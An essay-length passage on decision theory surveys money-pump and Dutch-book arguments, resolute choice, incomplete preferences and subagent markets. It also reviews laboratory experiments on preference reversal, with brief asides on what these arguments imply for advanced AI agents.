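Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* relies on a similar arrangement. The agent starts with one unit of each of three goods, so it can make any of the trades without making the others, and it prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up. It can see this without backward induction. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out, the agent must be able to hold different amounts of each good, and its preference for an extra unit must not depend on how many it already has. Fruit traded at a fixed rate meets both conditions, but academic posts don't. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also object that an agent's choice now might affect how rationally it chooses later.

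The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose view Rabinowicz reports and disputes, would say that Alice does nothing irrational when she pays the visitor. Refusing both at the market and at home would dominate what she does, but she can't make the second refusal while she is at the market. Neither of the options she has there dominates the other. Levi calls such a payment a tax on the agent's preferences, and holds that it isn't irrational to be liable to a tax. Gustafsson agrees that the professor's payment seems rational given the professor's preferences. But the argument is directed against those preferences, which make it impossible to keep the job for free.

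### Binding plans

Alice avoids her loss if she follows McClennen's policy. If she can decide at the market not to sell her orange at home, and can rely on herself to keep to that decision, she has no reason to pay the visitor. She ends the day with 8 apples and 1 orange.

The plan is better than the payment at either of Alice's rates, leaving her with 12 apples' worth rather than 11 at the market rate, and 10 rather than 9 at the home rate. This fits McClennen's justification for keeping to plans. As Rabinowicz (2014) explains it in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, the plan is a reasonable compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves, from which all of them can gain. At home, Alice gives up a sale that would be worth a quarter of an apple to her there, but the plan has saved her a whole apple.

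Gustafsson has an answer to this. By the time Alice is at home, the apple is safe whether she sells the orange or not, so saving it is no longer a reason to turn the visitor away. She needs some other reason, and Gustafsson examines six accounts of what it might be and rejects them all. Applied to Alice, the main possibilities are these:

- She still prefers to sell, but refuses because of the plan. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against one's own preference, all things considered.
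- Adopting the plan has changed her preference, so that she no longer wants to sell at that price. In that case she has escaped the loss by giving up the rate that caused it, which is what the argument told her to do.
- The plan has made her unable to sell, as if she had locked the orange in a box. But the original story didn't include a box, and using one might cost more than it saves.
- She now cares about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives her no reason to refuse once the reasons behind it have lapsed.

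Rabinowicz takes a more favourable view of resolute choice. A resolute agent "is not a robot". She faces each offer as a fresh choice and could depart from the plan, so we don't have to add a box to the story. But he regards keeping to a plan as a matter of self-control, which people have in different degrees and can improve with training. He thinks this ability is useful but not required by rationality. If Alice lacks it and therefore pays the visitor, each of her choices may still be rational.

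If Alice keeps to her plan, her behavior no longer shows inconsistent rates, at least in the trades the plan covers, because she now refuses at home the same prices she would refuse at the market. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) studies a related possibility. It calls a consumer effectively consistent if their tastes change over time but a single unchanging utility function can represent their plan. The paper gives conditions under which a consumer who ignores the coming change and one who anticipates it would make the same plan, and so would never revise it. Such consumers are less open to Dutch books, and they don't need special self-control. Alice doesn't meet this standard, because she would plan to keep her orange for free if she ignored the coming change in her rate, but she pays the visitor if she anticipates the change and can't bind herself.

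Her two rates can still cause losses after she has learned to keep to plans. If someone makes her an offer at home that she didn't foresee, her plan may not cover it, and she will use her home rate. Her plan also depends on where she makes it. At the market she would plan to treat an orange as worth 4 apples, and at home as worth 2. If she makes a new plan every week, wherever she is at the time, she may buy an orange for 3¾ apples under one plan and sell it for 2¼ under the next. To be safe, she needs a plan that lasts as long as she keeps trading. Her home rate would still affect how she feels about the visitor's offers, but she would follow the plan when responding to them.

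### What agents know about future offers

All of these results assume that the agent knows which offers are coming. Most agents have to guess. Suppose Alice is at the market with 8 apples and no oranges, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the visitor will come. If she buys an orange for 3¾ apples and the visitor comes, she will lose 1½ apples. If nobody comes, she will have gained ¼ of an apple by her market rate. If she goes by the average result, she buys when

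¼(1 − *p*) − 1½*p* > 0,

which means when *p* is less than 1/7. An Alice who expects a visitor one day in ten will therefore keep buying oranges, and will sometimes have to sell one at a loss.

Caution can also leave her worse off. If she already has an orange and thinks the chance of a visit is one half, she will give up as much as ⅞ of an apple to prevent one, even if nobody was going to come.

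These losses don't show that anything is wrong with her values, since a mistaken estimate could explain them, so arguments about rationality assume that the agent knows the set-up. Gustafsson mentions a slightly different condition, suggested by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which allows the exploiter to know more than the agent as long as the exploiter behaves as the agent expects.

There is less reason to assume that an agent knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards from them when predicting its behavior than when judging its rationality. In comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley called the assumption plausible when asking what preferences rationality requires, because without it we can blame a loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning instead of its preferences. But Thornley had become less convinced that it is reasonable to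 assume this knowledge when predicting the behavior of advanced artificial agents. If they won't know what trades are coming, simple money pumps may work on them, and that may be a reason to expect them not to have circular preferences. Thornley suggested this tentatively, because other considerations count against it.

So ignorance of future offers weakens the charge of irrationality but makes the loss more likely. An artificial agent that trades at two rates without knowing who will approach it next is in the same position as the short-sighted Alice. Its designers may want it to trade at a single rate even if they don't think trading at two is irrational.

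### Whether exploitation only dramatises a fault

Some philosophers think that none of this affects the main point. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) describes a 2013 argument by Gustafsson that the threat of losing money is only a dramatic device. Suppose nobody offers Mr. S. any trades, and he just has to choose one of the three jobs. Whichever he takes, he will prefer one of the others. He can't use his preferences to reach a choice he is satisfied with, and that is a fault even if he never meets a greedy dean.

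Levy compares this with David Lewis's view of Dutch books. Lewis observed that few people try to exploit others with Dutch books, and that anyone who sees such a person coming can refuse to trade. For him, the point of the argument is that a person open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

Levy rejects Gustafsson's version because a person's preferences between pairs of options may not settle what they prefer when all the options are available. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man named Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but cultured to choose Rome over the mountains. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome. Gustafsson's 2022 book treats a similar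 case by counting staying at home as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not, which removes the cycle. But Levy argues that the objection holds even for people who have no such reason for their preferences, since they may prefer C to A when those are the only options and still be content to choose A when B is also available.

Alice also passes the test of a single choice. If we offer her all three outcomes in the table above, she will take 8 apples and 1 orange at the market, or 10¼ apples at home. In each context, she prefers none of the other outcomes to the one she takes.

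Lewis's diagnosis fits this agent better, since she considers swapping an orange for 3 apples a loss at the market and a gain at home. But these opinions contradict each other only if the swap is the same in both places, and counting the apples she loses can't establish that it is.

A more general doubt is whether a loss shows that anything is wrong with the agent's attitudes. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) uses the phrase "by their fruits" for arguments that judge states of mind by the choices they lead to. Christensen (1996) notes that many people have thought that rules for rational belief don't follow from guaranteed betting losses. Rabinowicz argues that we should also ask whether an attitude has good grounds. A woman who expects someone to brainwash her tomorrow has good reason to distrust the opinions she will hold then. A bookmaker can profit from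 that distrust with a series of bets over the two days, but this doesn't make her distrust irrational.

Rabinowicz also describes a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Of three things they might own, the wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. If they start with *x*, a trader can give the wife *y* for *x*, then the husband *z* for *y*, then the wife *x* for *z*, charging a little each time. The couple end up with *x* again and less money, though neither has circular preferences and both may know exactly what is happening.

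Alice at the market and Alice at home are like this couple, with a fruit bowl as their shared property. The comparison works as a defense of her only if each of her rates has some justification, as each spouse's preferences may. If she values an orange at 4 apples at the market only because of a fine display, her market rate is poorly justified even if no visitor ever comes.

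## A market that trades inconsistently and still cannot be exploited

The trader who exploited the married couple dealt with one spouse at a time. If every swap had needed both spouses' consent, the scheme would have stopped at its second step, because the wife prefers *y* to *z* and would have blocked her husband from trading *y* for *z*. A group whose members can each block a trade is hard to exploit, even if the group has no consistent exchange rates. But the same vetoes can also prevent trades that would have benefited everyone in it.

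### Peppers and mushrooms

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, explored this in a dialogue that reworks a real conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth. Their example is a market with two goods and two traders. Call the traders Pia, who cares more about peppers, and Max, who cares more about mushrooms (in the dialogue they are Alice and Bob). Their utility functions are

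U(Pia) = log₁₀(*p*) + log₁₀₀(*m*)
U(Max) = log₁₀₀(*p*) + log₁₀(*m*),

where *p* and *m* are the trader's own peppers and mushrooms. A logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10, so Pia accepts a trade exactly when it raises *p* × *p* × *m*, and Max accepts one exactly when it raises *p* × *m* × *m*.

Each trader is as consistent as the agent with utility ln(*a*) + ln(*o*), but the market they form is not. Suppose it holds 20 peppers and 10 mushrooms in total, and an outsider offers 20 peppers for 5 mushrooms. If Pia owns nearly everything, she accepts, because her product rises from 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 to 40 × 40 × 5 = 8,000. If Max owns nearly everything, he refuses, because his product would fall from 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 to 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000. For very small trades, the market's rate is 1 pepper per mushroom when Pia is the owner and 4 when Max is. The market's total holdings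 are the same in both cases, so the context that changes the rate is who owns them.

The dialogue makes a slightly different point, that two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer. Its figures contain a calculus error, and at the correct holdings both traders would refuse the offer it describes. The point does hold for a more generous offer. At a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, Pia has no wish to trade when she has 6 peppers for each mushroom, and Max has none when he has 1½. If Pia has 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, she will give up 10 mushrooms for 60 peppers. Max would refuse the same trade if he had 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms. An outsider who knows only the price therefore can't predict the response.

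An adversary would profit if it could buy mushrooms for a little over 1 pepper each while Pia owns most of the stock, then sell them back for nearly 4 each once Max owns most of it. But the stock would first have to pass from Pia to Max, and Pia won't give it away.

Cleverer schemes also fail if Pia and Max have already made every deal with each other that would benefit one without harming the other. Suppose a chain of trades left the market with fewer peppers and no extra mushrooms, but left neither trader worse off by their own standards. Then Pia and Max could have divided their original stock the same way without the outsider and had peppers left over. That would have been another deal worth making, and we assumed none remained. If such deals do remain, an outsider can profit by carrying goods between them, as a shopkeeper does, but neither trader loses by it.

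Wentworth had generalized from such cases in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents*. Financial markets are the standard example of something nobody can easily exploit, yet a market in general has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. The essay argues that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, match those of a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. For example, if one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. It won't pay to switch in either direction, so nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades.

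### Certain losses and certain gains

The market of Pia and Max cannot be exploited, but it can miss gains. Suppose an outsider proposes that Pia give up 1 pepper and Max receive 2 mushrooms. Pia refuses, since she would get nothing. The outsider then proposes that Pia receive 3 peppers and Max give up 2 mushrooms, and Max refuses for the same reason. Accepting both proposals would have given Pia 2 more peppers and left Max with as many mushrooms as before.

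An agent can therefore avoid guaranteed losses and still pass up guaranteed gains. It avoids guaranteed losses if it never accepts a set of trades that leaves it with less of one thing and no more of anything else. It takes guaranteed gains if it never refuses a set of trades that would leave it with more of one thing and no less of anything else. In the dialogue, Wentworth calls the first property weak efficiency and the two together strong efficiency. Soares accepts the distinction and admits to sometimes blurring it by using "you can't pump money out of it" as shorthand for both.

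Only an agent that meets both standards must have a single price. Suppose that in each context Alice buys oranges at any price up to a limit *b* and sells them at any price at or above a minimum *s*.

- If *b* in one context is higher than *s* in another, an adversary can exploit the difference as before. To avoid certain losses, she needs every *b* to be no higher than any *s*.
- If *b* in one context is lower than *s* in another, there are two prices between them, *x* and a higher price *y*, such that she refuses to buy at *x* in the first context and refuses to sell at *y* in the second. Accepting both would have earned her *y* − *x* apples. To take certain gains, she needs every *b* to be no lower than any *s*.

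Together, these conditions make all her buying and selling limits equal, so she has one price for an orange in every context. With more kinds of fruit, each pair likewise has a single rate, and the rates around any closed chain must multiply to 1, so one price list gives all the rates. The proof assumes that Alice has enough fruit to make any of the trades, that the contexts are linked, and that each offer will arrive regardless of how she answers the others.

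Where outcomes are uncertain, the two standards settle less. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which the player can decline to bet or pick a whole number, losing if it matches a hidden number and winning otherwise. Declining is not dominated, because every pick loses in some case. But it doesn't maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities the player assigns. There are infinitely many numbers, so some have a tiny probability of being the hidden one, and picking one of those is a better bet than declining. A reader objected that a player who declines is passing up free money, which is fair, but the gain isn't certain.

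The player who declines at any odds violates *continuity*, an axiom of expected utility theory that requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found an exploitation argument for this axiom. The closest argument shows that some agents who violate it would pay a fixed sum, such as a penny, to avoid a risk no matter how small it is, which may be foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss.

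### One trader with a spread

A single agent can behave like the market by demanding a margin on every trade. Suppose Alice still values an orange at 4 apples at the market and 2 at home, but trades only if she gains at least 1 apple at her current rate. At the market, she buys an orange for at most 3 apples and sells one for at least 5. At home, she buys for at most 1 and sells for at least 3.

Without the margin, an adversary could have made nearly 2 apples per orange. With it, the adversary gets at most 3 apples for an orange at the market and must give at least 3 to get it back at the trader's home, so the adversary can't profit. The trader's central rates are still just as inconsistent, but she doesn't trade at them.

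The margin makes her refuse some trades that would benefit her. Suppose someone at home offers her an orange for 1½ apples, and someone at the market offers her 4½ apples for an orange. She refuses both offers, though each is half an apple better than her central rate in that context. Accepting both would have left her with the same number of oranges and 3 more apples.

The table shows how the size of the margin affects the two kinds of failure. The last column gives the upper limit on what she can pass up by refusing one purchase and one sale.

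| Central rates (apples per orange) | Margin | Adversary's largest gain per orange | Largest gain Alice can pass up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 | ½ | 1 | 3 |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 and 2 | 1½ | 0 | 5 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no margin, Alice fails by both standards. Widening the margin protects her from the adversary but makes her miss better deals, and beyond 1 apple it only increases what she can miss. A single rate of 3 apples does better than any of these margins.

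The general condition for exploitation depends only on the prices at which an agent actually trades. An adversary can profit if and only if

highest buying price − lowest selling price > cost of moving the good,

where the two prices may come from any of the linked contexts. If the agent's spread is the same in both contexts, it protects the agent whenever it is at least as large as the difference between the two central rates. Alice's spread is 2 apples, the distance from 3 to 5 or from 1 to 3, and her central rates differ by 2. If moving an orange costs the adversary half an apple, a spread of 1½ is enough.

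The condition can also be stated by treating each pair of limits as a range of values. At the market, Alice accepts only trades that don't lose at any value of an orange between 3 and 5 apples. At home, her range is 1 to 3. The two ranges share only one value, 3 apples, and no trade she accepts in either place loses at that value. If her margin were ½, the ranges would be 3½ to 4½ and 1½ to 2½, and no single value would justify all her trades. Leaving aside the adversary's costs, an agent is safe exactly when its ranges in all linked contexts share at least one value.

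*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) formalizes this idea. It takes a standard set of axioms for expected utility and drops the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of options. The agent's preferences then correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two of its members, just as Alice's range includes every value between 3 and 5.

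### Side deals

Soares doubts that capable traders would keep passing up free peppers. Pia and Max could accept both of the outsider's proposals, and Pia could then give Max one of her 2 extra peppers, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Since both want more peppers, they would work hard to set up such a side deal.

They may not even need to exchange anything afterwards. Suppose they know that the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Pia gains $1,000,000 and Max loses $1, or Max gains $1,000,000 and Pia loses $1. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, both greatly improve their prospects.

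Wentworth objects that utility functions alone don't determine how the traders should divide a gain. Max's utility function would represent the same preferences if all its numbers were doubled, so the sum of the two traders' utilities isn't meaningful. Soares agrees that the traders need something else, such as a shared idea of what is fair, but expects capable agents to have it.

Wentworth calls this "something of an update", but points out that such an argument won't lead to side deals between the pancreas and the thalamus over the body's energy supply, or within the chemistry of a bacterium. Even the best financial markets consist of people who coordinate poorly. Competition tends to remove systems that lose resources to others, but Wentworth sees no equally strong pressure on systems that only miss a gain. Soares concedes that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed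 gains than at avoiding money pumps, but doesn't think this is much evidence about highly capable ones.

Soares's argument eventually changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract the claim that nothing is wrong with a committee that keeps whatever it has. They imagine sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy less than either and Lorell likes it more than either. If they have mushroom, Wentworth blocks a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, Lorell blocks a change to pepperoni. So they can be stuck with mushroom even if they will have the chance to reach pepperoni by way of anchovy.

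Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. Wentworth would allow the change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell the change from anchovy to pepperoni. This might favour one of them if one kind of offer is more common, so each veto would lapse only with some probability, chosen so that they can expect anchovy as often as before. They can then expect pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want.

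If both vetoes lapse, the committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them. They also ask economists who believe that markets lack a single utility function why they aren't rich yet. Someone could charge for arranging the missing contracts, and everyone would still gain.

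The contract requires both parties to agree on how likely the various offers are and to have a way to compensate each other for what they give up. One reader gives the example of a choice between an outcome where only Wentworth survives and one where only Lorell does. Each would veto a switch to the outcome where he dies, and no later trade could compensate him. Pia and Max can compensate each other with peppers, so Soares's reply works well for them if they can communicate and trust each other.

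### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that an agent can take the certain gains without satisfying *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Alice has a similar gap at the market. She won't swap an orange for 4 apples or 4 apples for an orange, and she still won't swap if offered 4½ apples for the orange.

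Gaps permit trades that lose money, but they don't compel anyone to make them. In a money pump that Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang, someone starts with the egg and a dollar. They have no preference between this and the album, so they may swap. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests that they can prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, they then won't accept the egg without it.

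This rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has no circular preferences or similar faults. That could happen only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had passed up, and an agent who looked ahead would have avoided that.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley, and reports that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. They require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled consistently. Alice meets this weaker requirement with a margin of 1 apple, but not with a margin of ½. With the 1-apple margin, valuing an orange at 3 apples everywhere would fit every trade she accepts.

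Yudkowsky rejected the argument in the comments on Thornley's post. He wrote that if an agent has no preference between two goods, it shouldn't object when an adversary swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object to any swap that left it with something worse than an option it had turned down.

Yudkowsky then compared the agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit only because it doesn't want anything. He argued that an agent that avoids domination by refusing to compare its options isn't much more impressive. He asked for a concrete example of something that is good at steering the future, doesn't maximise expected utility, and isn't dominated. Thornley described an agent that has no preference between options A and B, and still has none when A gets slightly worse, but Yudkowsky wanted to know what such an agent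 would do.

Suppose Alice thinks an orange is worth somewhere between 3 and 5 apples, in every context. She will always buy an orange for 2 apples and always sell one for 6. She may choose either option when offered an orange or 4 apples, and likewise when offered an orange or 4½ apples, although she always takes 4½ apples over 4. No single value for an orange explains this pattern. Now suppose she knows that one person will offer to sell her an orange for 3½ apples and another will offer to buy one from her for 4½. She may refuse either offer, but she won't refuse both, because accepting both gives her an extra apple whatever an orange is worth.

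Thornley calls the policy she follows the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule for choosing under several sets of probabilities. An agent following it rejects any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. The rule also leads the pizza committee to give up mushroom without a contract. If Wentworth and Lorell know they can change to anchovy and then to pepperoni, they make at least the first change, because keeping mushroom is worse for both of them than making the two changes.

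Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves general results for a closely related rule. The agent excludes any currently acceptable plan that was worse, at an earlier stage, than another currently acceptable plan. An agent that follows this rule and has no cycles in its preferences avoids guaranteed losses and takes guaranteed gains. The proofs cover agents that reconsider their plans at every step and agents that reason backwards from the last choice, and extend to uncertain outcomes. Agents that commit to a plan in advance avoid the problem by construction.

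The rule might still fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences, because each choice rules out others. If Alice once turns down 4½ apples for an orange, she may have to act from then on as if oranges were worth at least that much. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that no gaps close unless new options appear, and that the number of options the agent can't compare permanently limits how many gaps close.

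Thornley hopes that gaps like these can help engineers build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and was still developing this approach in 2025. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict how advanced AI will behave, but doesn't pursue the point.

### Gains the agent cannot foresee

Wentworth replied to Thornley that an agent usually doesn't know which trades will be available. When someone offers to replace the mushroom pizza with anchovy, the two owners may not know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley answered that they can treat the change to anchovy as a gamble with some chance of leading to pepperoni. If neither the gamble nor the mushroom pizza is better for both of them, they may choose either without making a mistake. If they don't foresee an offer at all, missing it gives them no reason to change their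 preferences.

I find this convincing as a defence of the agent's rationality, but a single price still has a practical advantage. Suppose the Alice who values an orange at between 3 and 5 apples refuses to buy one for 3½ on Monday. On Tuesday, a stranger unexpectedly offers 4½ apples for an orange, and she refuses again. Accepting both offers would have gained her an apple. If she had valued an orange at exactly 4 apples, she would have accepted both without needing to know on Monday what would happen on Tuesday. An agent with a single price never misses a sure gain of this kind, as long as the offers it receives don't depend on how it answered earlier ones.

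When later offers depend on earlier answers, the advantage of fixing choices in advance can disappear. Thornley imagines a short-sighted agent that must choose between A and B. Choosing B has an even chance of leading to an offer of something better than A, and choosing A has an even chance of leading to an offer of something better than B. Fixing the agent's choice in advance would not reduce its chance of missing out, which is one half whether it always takes A, always takes B or picks at random.

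Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer might still give a short-sighted agent complete preferences so that it would miss fewer gains. That choice would reflect the designer's judgment that the missed gains mattered more than whatever purpose the gaps in the agent's preferences served, not a discovery by the agent that the gaps were a mistake.

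## Experiments that charged people for inconsistent prices

Economists have run money pumps on real people. Their experiments exploit *preference reversal*, the common habit of choosing one bet over another but putting a higher price on the rejected bet.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Suppose a "likely bet" has an 81% chance of paying £4 and a "long shot" has a 19% chance of paying £18. On average they pay almost the same, £3.24 and £3.42. Many people take the likely bet when they have to pick one, but name a higher price for the long shot when they value each bet separately.

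Swapping the long shot for the likely bet means giving up £14 of prize money for an extra 62 percentage points of chance. People whose preferences reverse accept this trade when they choose between the bets but reject it when they price them, because they put a lower price on the likely bet. The two contexts differ only in the type of question. People's holdings and the bets stay the same, so neither of the usual justifications for a change in rate applies.

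Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) first reported such reversals in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. The two psychologists had noticed earlier that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chance of winning, while their prices depended mostly on the size of the prize, so they designed pairs in which one bet was likelier to win and the other had a larger prize. According to Braga's (2003) research survey, *Preference Reversal*, when people named selling prices for imaginary bets, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the likely bet with a higher price for the long shot. Only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. With real bets, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

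Careless answers should produce reversals of both kinds, so the lopsided figures suggest a systematic pattern. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted this, and designed experiments in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that people without money at stake weren't trying. But the share of likely-bet choices that clashed with the prices was 56% among people paid a flat $7 and 70% among people who played or sold their bets for real.

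To get honest prices, Grether and Plott used a procedure that later experimenters also adopted. A participant imagines owning a bet and names the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they play the bet. A participant who names too high a price may miss an offer worth more to them than the bet, and one who names too low a price may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to them.

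Some theorists showed that this procedure could make people look inconsistent when their preferences were consistent but violated certain axioms about combining risks. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman therefore replaced it in 1990. Their experiment used the prices only to rank the two bets, and a random device decided whether participants would play the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher. The usual reversal still made up 45% of responses, and the opposite reversal made up 4%.

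They also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 cases of reversal, the sum lay between the person's prices for the two bets. About two-thirds of the time, the person chose the sum over either bet, although they had priced the long shot above it. Only 10% of the cases were true circles, in which the person preferred the long shot to the money, the money to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot. Unlike Mr. S., most of these people did not make choices that ran in a circle, so an adversary who offered them only choices, without asking for prices, would have found few cycles to exploit.

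The leading explanation is that people price a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting down too little for the risk. A long shot needs a much bigger adjustment than a likely bet, so it ends up overpriced. If so, the reversals should change when people answer in something other than money. Robin Cubitt, Alistair Munro and Chris Starmer asked people what chance of winning £10 would be as good as each bet, and the two kinds of reversal became about equally common. Collins and James also found fewer reversals when people answered in probabilities (*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, 2015).

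### Running the pump

Suppose a person prices the long shot at £5 and the likely bet at £3, but prefers the likely bet. An adversary sells them the long shot for £5, swaps it for the likely bet, and then buys the likely bet back for £3. The person again has no bet, but has lost £2.

Lichtenstein talked a student through these steps in an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed. The student had chosen the likely bet over the long shot all three times, but had priced the likely bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the likely bet, and bought that back for 401, which left him 149 points down. Before the last trade, he saw that he was losing, and he asked how many times they were going to go through this.

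Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien carried out these trades with participants in a 1985 study. Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced each bet, then did the same again. In some sessions, at the end of each run, the experimenters put people through one round of the money pump for every pair they had reversed. Beforehand, participants knew only that the experimenter could make any trade with them that matched their answers. In these sessions, the average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 in the first run to 1.60 in the second, compared with a fall from 1.89 to 1.68 in sessions without the pump.

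Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone has exploited them. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the group that faced the pump started with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group. The size of the reversals is slightly better evidence, since the average gap between the two prices in a reversal fell by 46% with the pump and 29% without it.

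The person in the example buys the long shot for £5, but experimenters usually ask for the lowest price at which people would sell it, which may be more than the most they would pay. Berg and colleagues therefore used a different pricing method in some sessions and got much the same results.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reduced the design to little more than the money pump. Each of 83 participants saw three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. For each pair, they said which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each, knowing that they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. If their prices contradicted their preference, they went through one round of the pump and lost real money. They then answered again about the same pair, and moved on only when their prices matched their preference.

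On the first pair, 29 of the 83 participants reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The table divides the participants at each stage by whether they had already lost money on an earlier pair.

| Pair of bets | Reversals among people who had already lost money | Reversals among people who hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 29 of 83 |
| Second | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

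On the second pair, the two groups reversed at similar rates, although everyone in the first group had already shown that they were prone to reversing. On the third pair, 6 of the people who had never lost money reversed, even though they had answered consistently twice, compared with only 1 of the 40 who had paid for an earlier mistake. The numbers are small, but paying for a mistake seems to have taught people more than answering the questions alone.

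It is less clear what they learned, because nobody in this experiment ever played a bet. As Braga points out, this made their real preferences between the bets irrelevant. Someone with no interest in either bet could avoid every loss by pricing the one they named as their favourite at least as high as the other. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn to make two answers agree when disagreement costs them money, but not that they thought the bets were worth the prices they settled on.

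### Corrections that carried over

If people only learn to protect themselves from a money pump, they should go back to their old habits wherever nobody can run one. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested this by putting people in a market-like setting where preference reversals cost them money, and also asking them about bets that nobody would trade on. Some of these bets were hypothetical, and some offered experiences of nature as prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

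The correction carried over. People stopped reversing in the unprotected setting as well, mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot.

These contexts were not linked in the sense used earlier, because an adversary cannot sell someone a hypothetical chance of seeing a bear and then buy it back for less. The participants had nothing to lose by pricing that chance inconsistently, so the threat of loss alone can't explain why they changed. They seem to have taken a general lesson from the trades in which they had lost money.

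Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, found that explaining the money pump to people with hypothetical examples had a similar effect to real losses. Lichtenstein's student, who had just lost 149 imaginary points, was slower to change his answers, though he said he might change something if he had more time to think.

Cherry and Shogren also found that experience of the pump, real or hypothetical, tended to lower the prices people later put on other long shots, including ones that weren't part of a pair. This is puzzling if people learn consistency from the pump, because when someone prices a single bet and makes no choice, there is nothing for the price to be inconsistent with. People may have noticed how little a small chance of a large prize was worth to them, or they may have learned a rule of thumb to name lower prices for long shots.

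### Auctions without a pump

Most people trade in markets all their lives without anyone running a money pump on them. If ordinary trading also made people consistent, preference reversal would matter little outside the laboratory.

*The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) seemed to show that repeated auctions stop preference reversals from going mostly in one direction. The experiment used two bets, one likely to win and the other a long shot. In each auction, five people offered to sell a bet. The person with the lowest asking price sold it for the second-lowest price, and the other four played their bets. After five auctions for each bet, people chose between the two. Among those with money at stake who chose the likely bet, 75% had priced the long shot higher in the first auction, but only 28% had done so in the fifth. Among those who chose the long shot, the share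 who had priced the likely bet higher rose from 8% to 33%.

Errors that are equally common in both directions are easier for an economist to treat as random noise, but the people who make them can still be exploited. If someone chooses the long shot but prices the likely bet higher, an adversary can run the pump by reversing the trades. The percentages in Braga's survey imply that 29 of the 60 comparisons were inconsistent at first and 18 still were at the end.

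The auctions may also have lowered prices for a reason unrelated to consistency. Participants tended to move their asking prices towards the last market price, which was the second-lowest of five asking prices and so lower than most of them. Asking prices for long shots vary more than those for likely bets, so they had further to fall.

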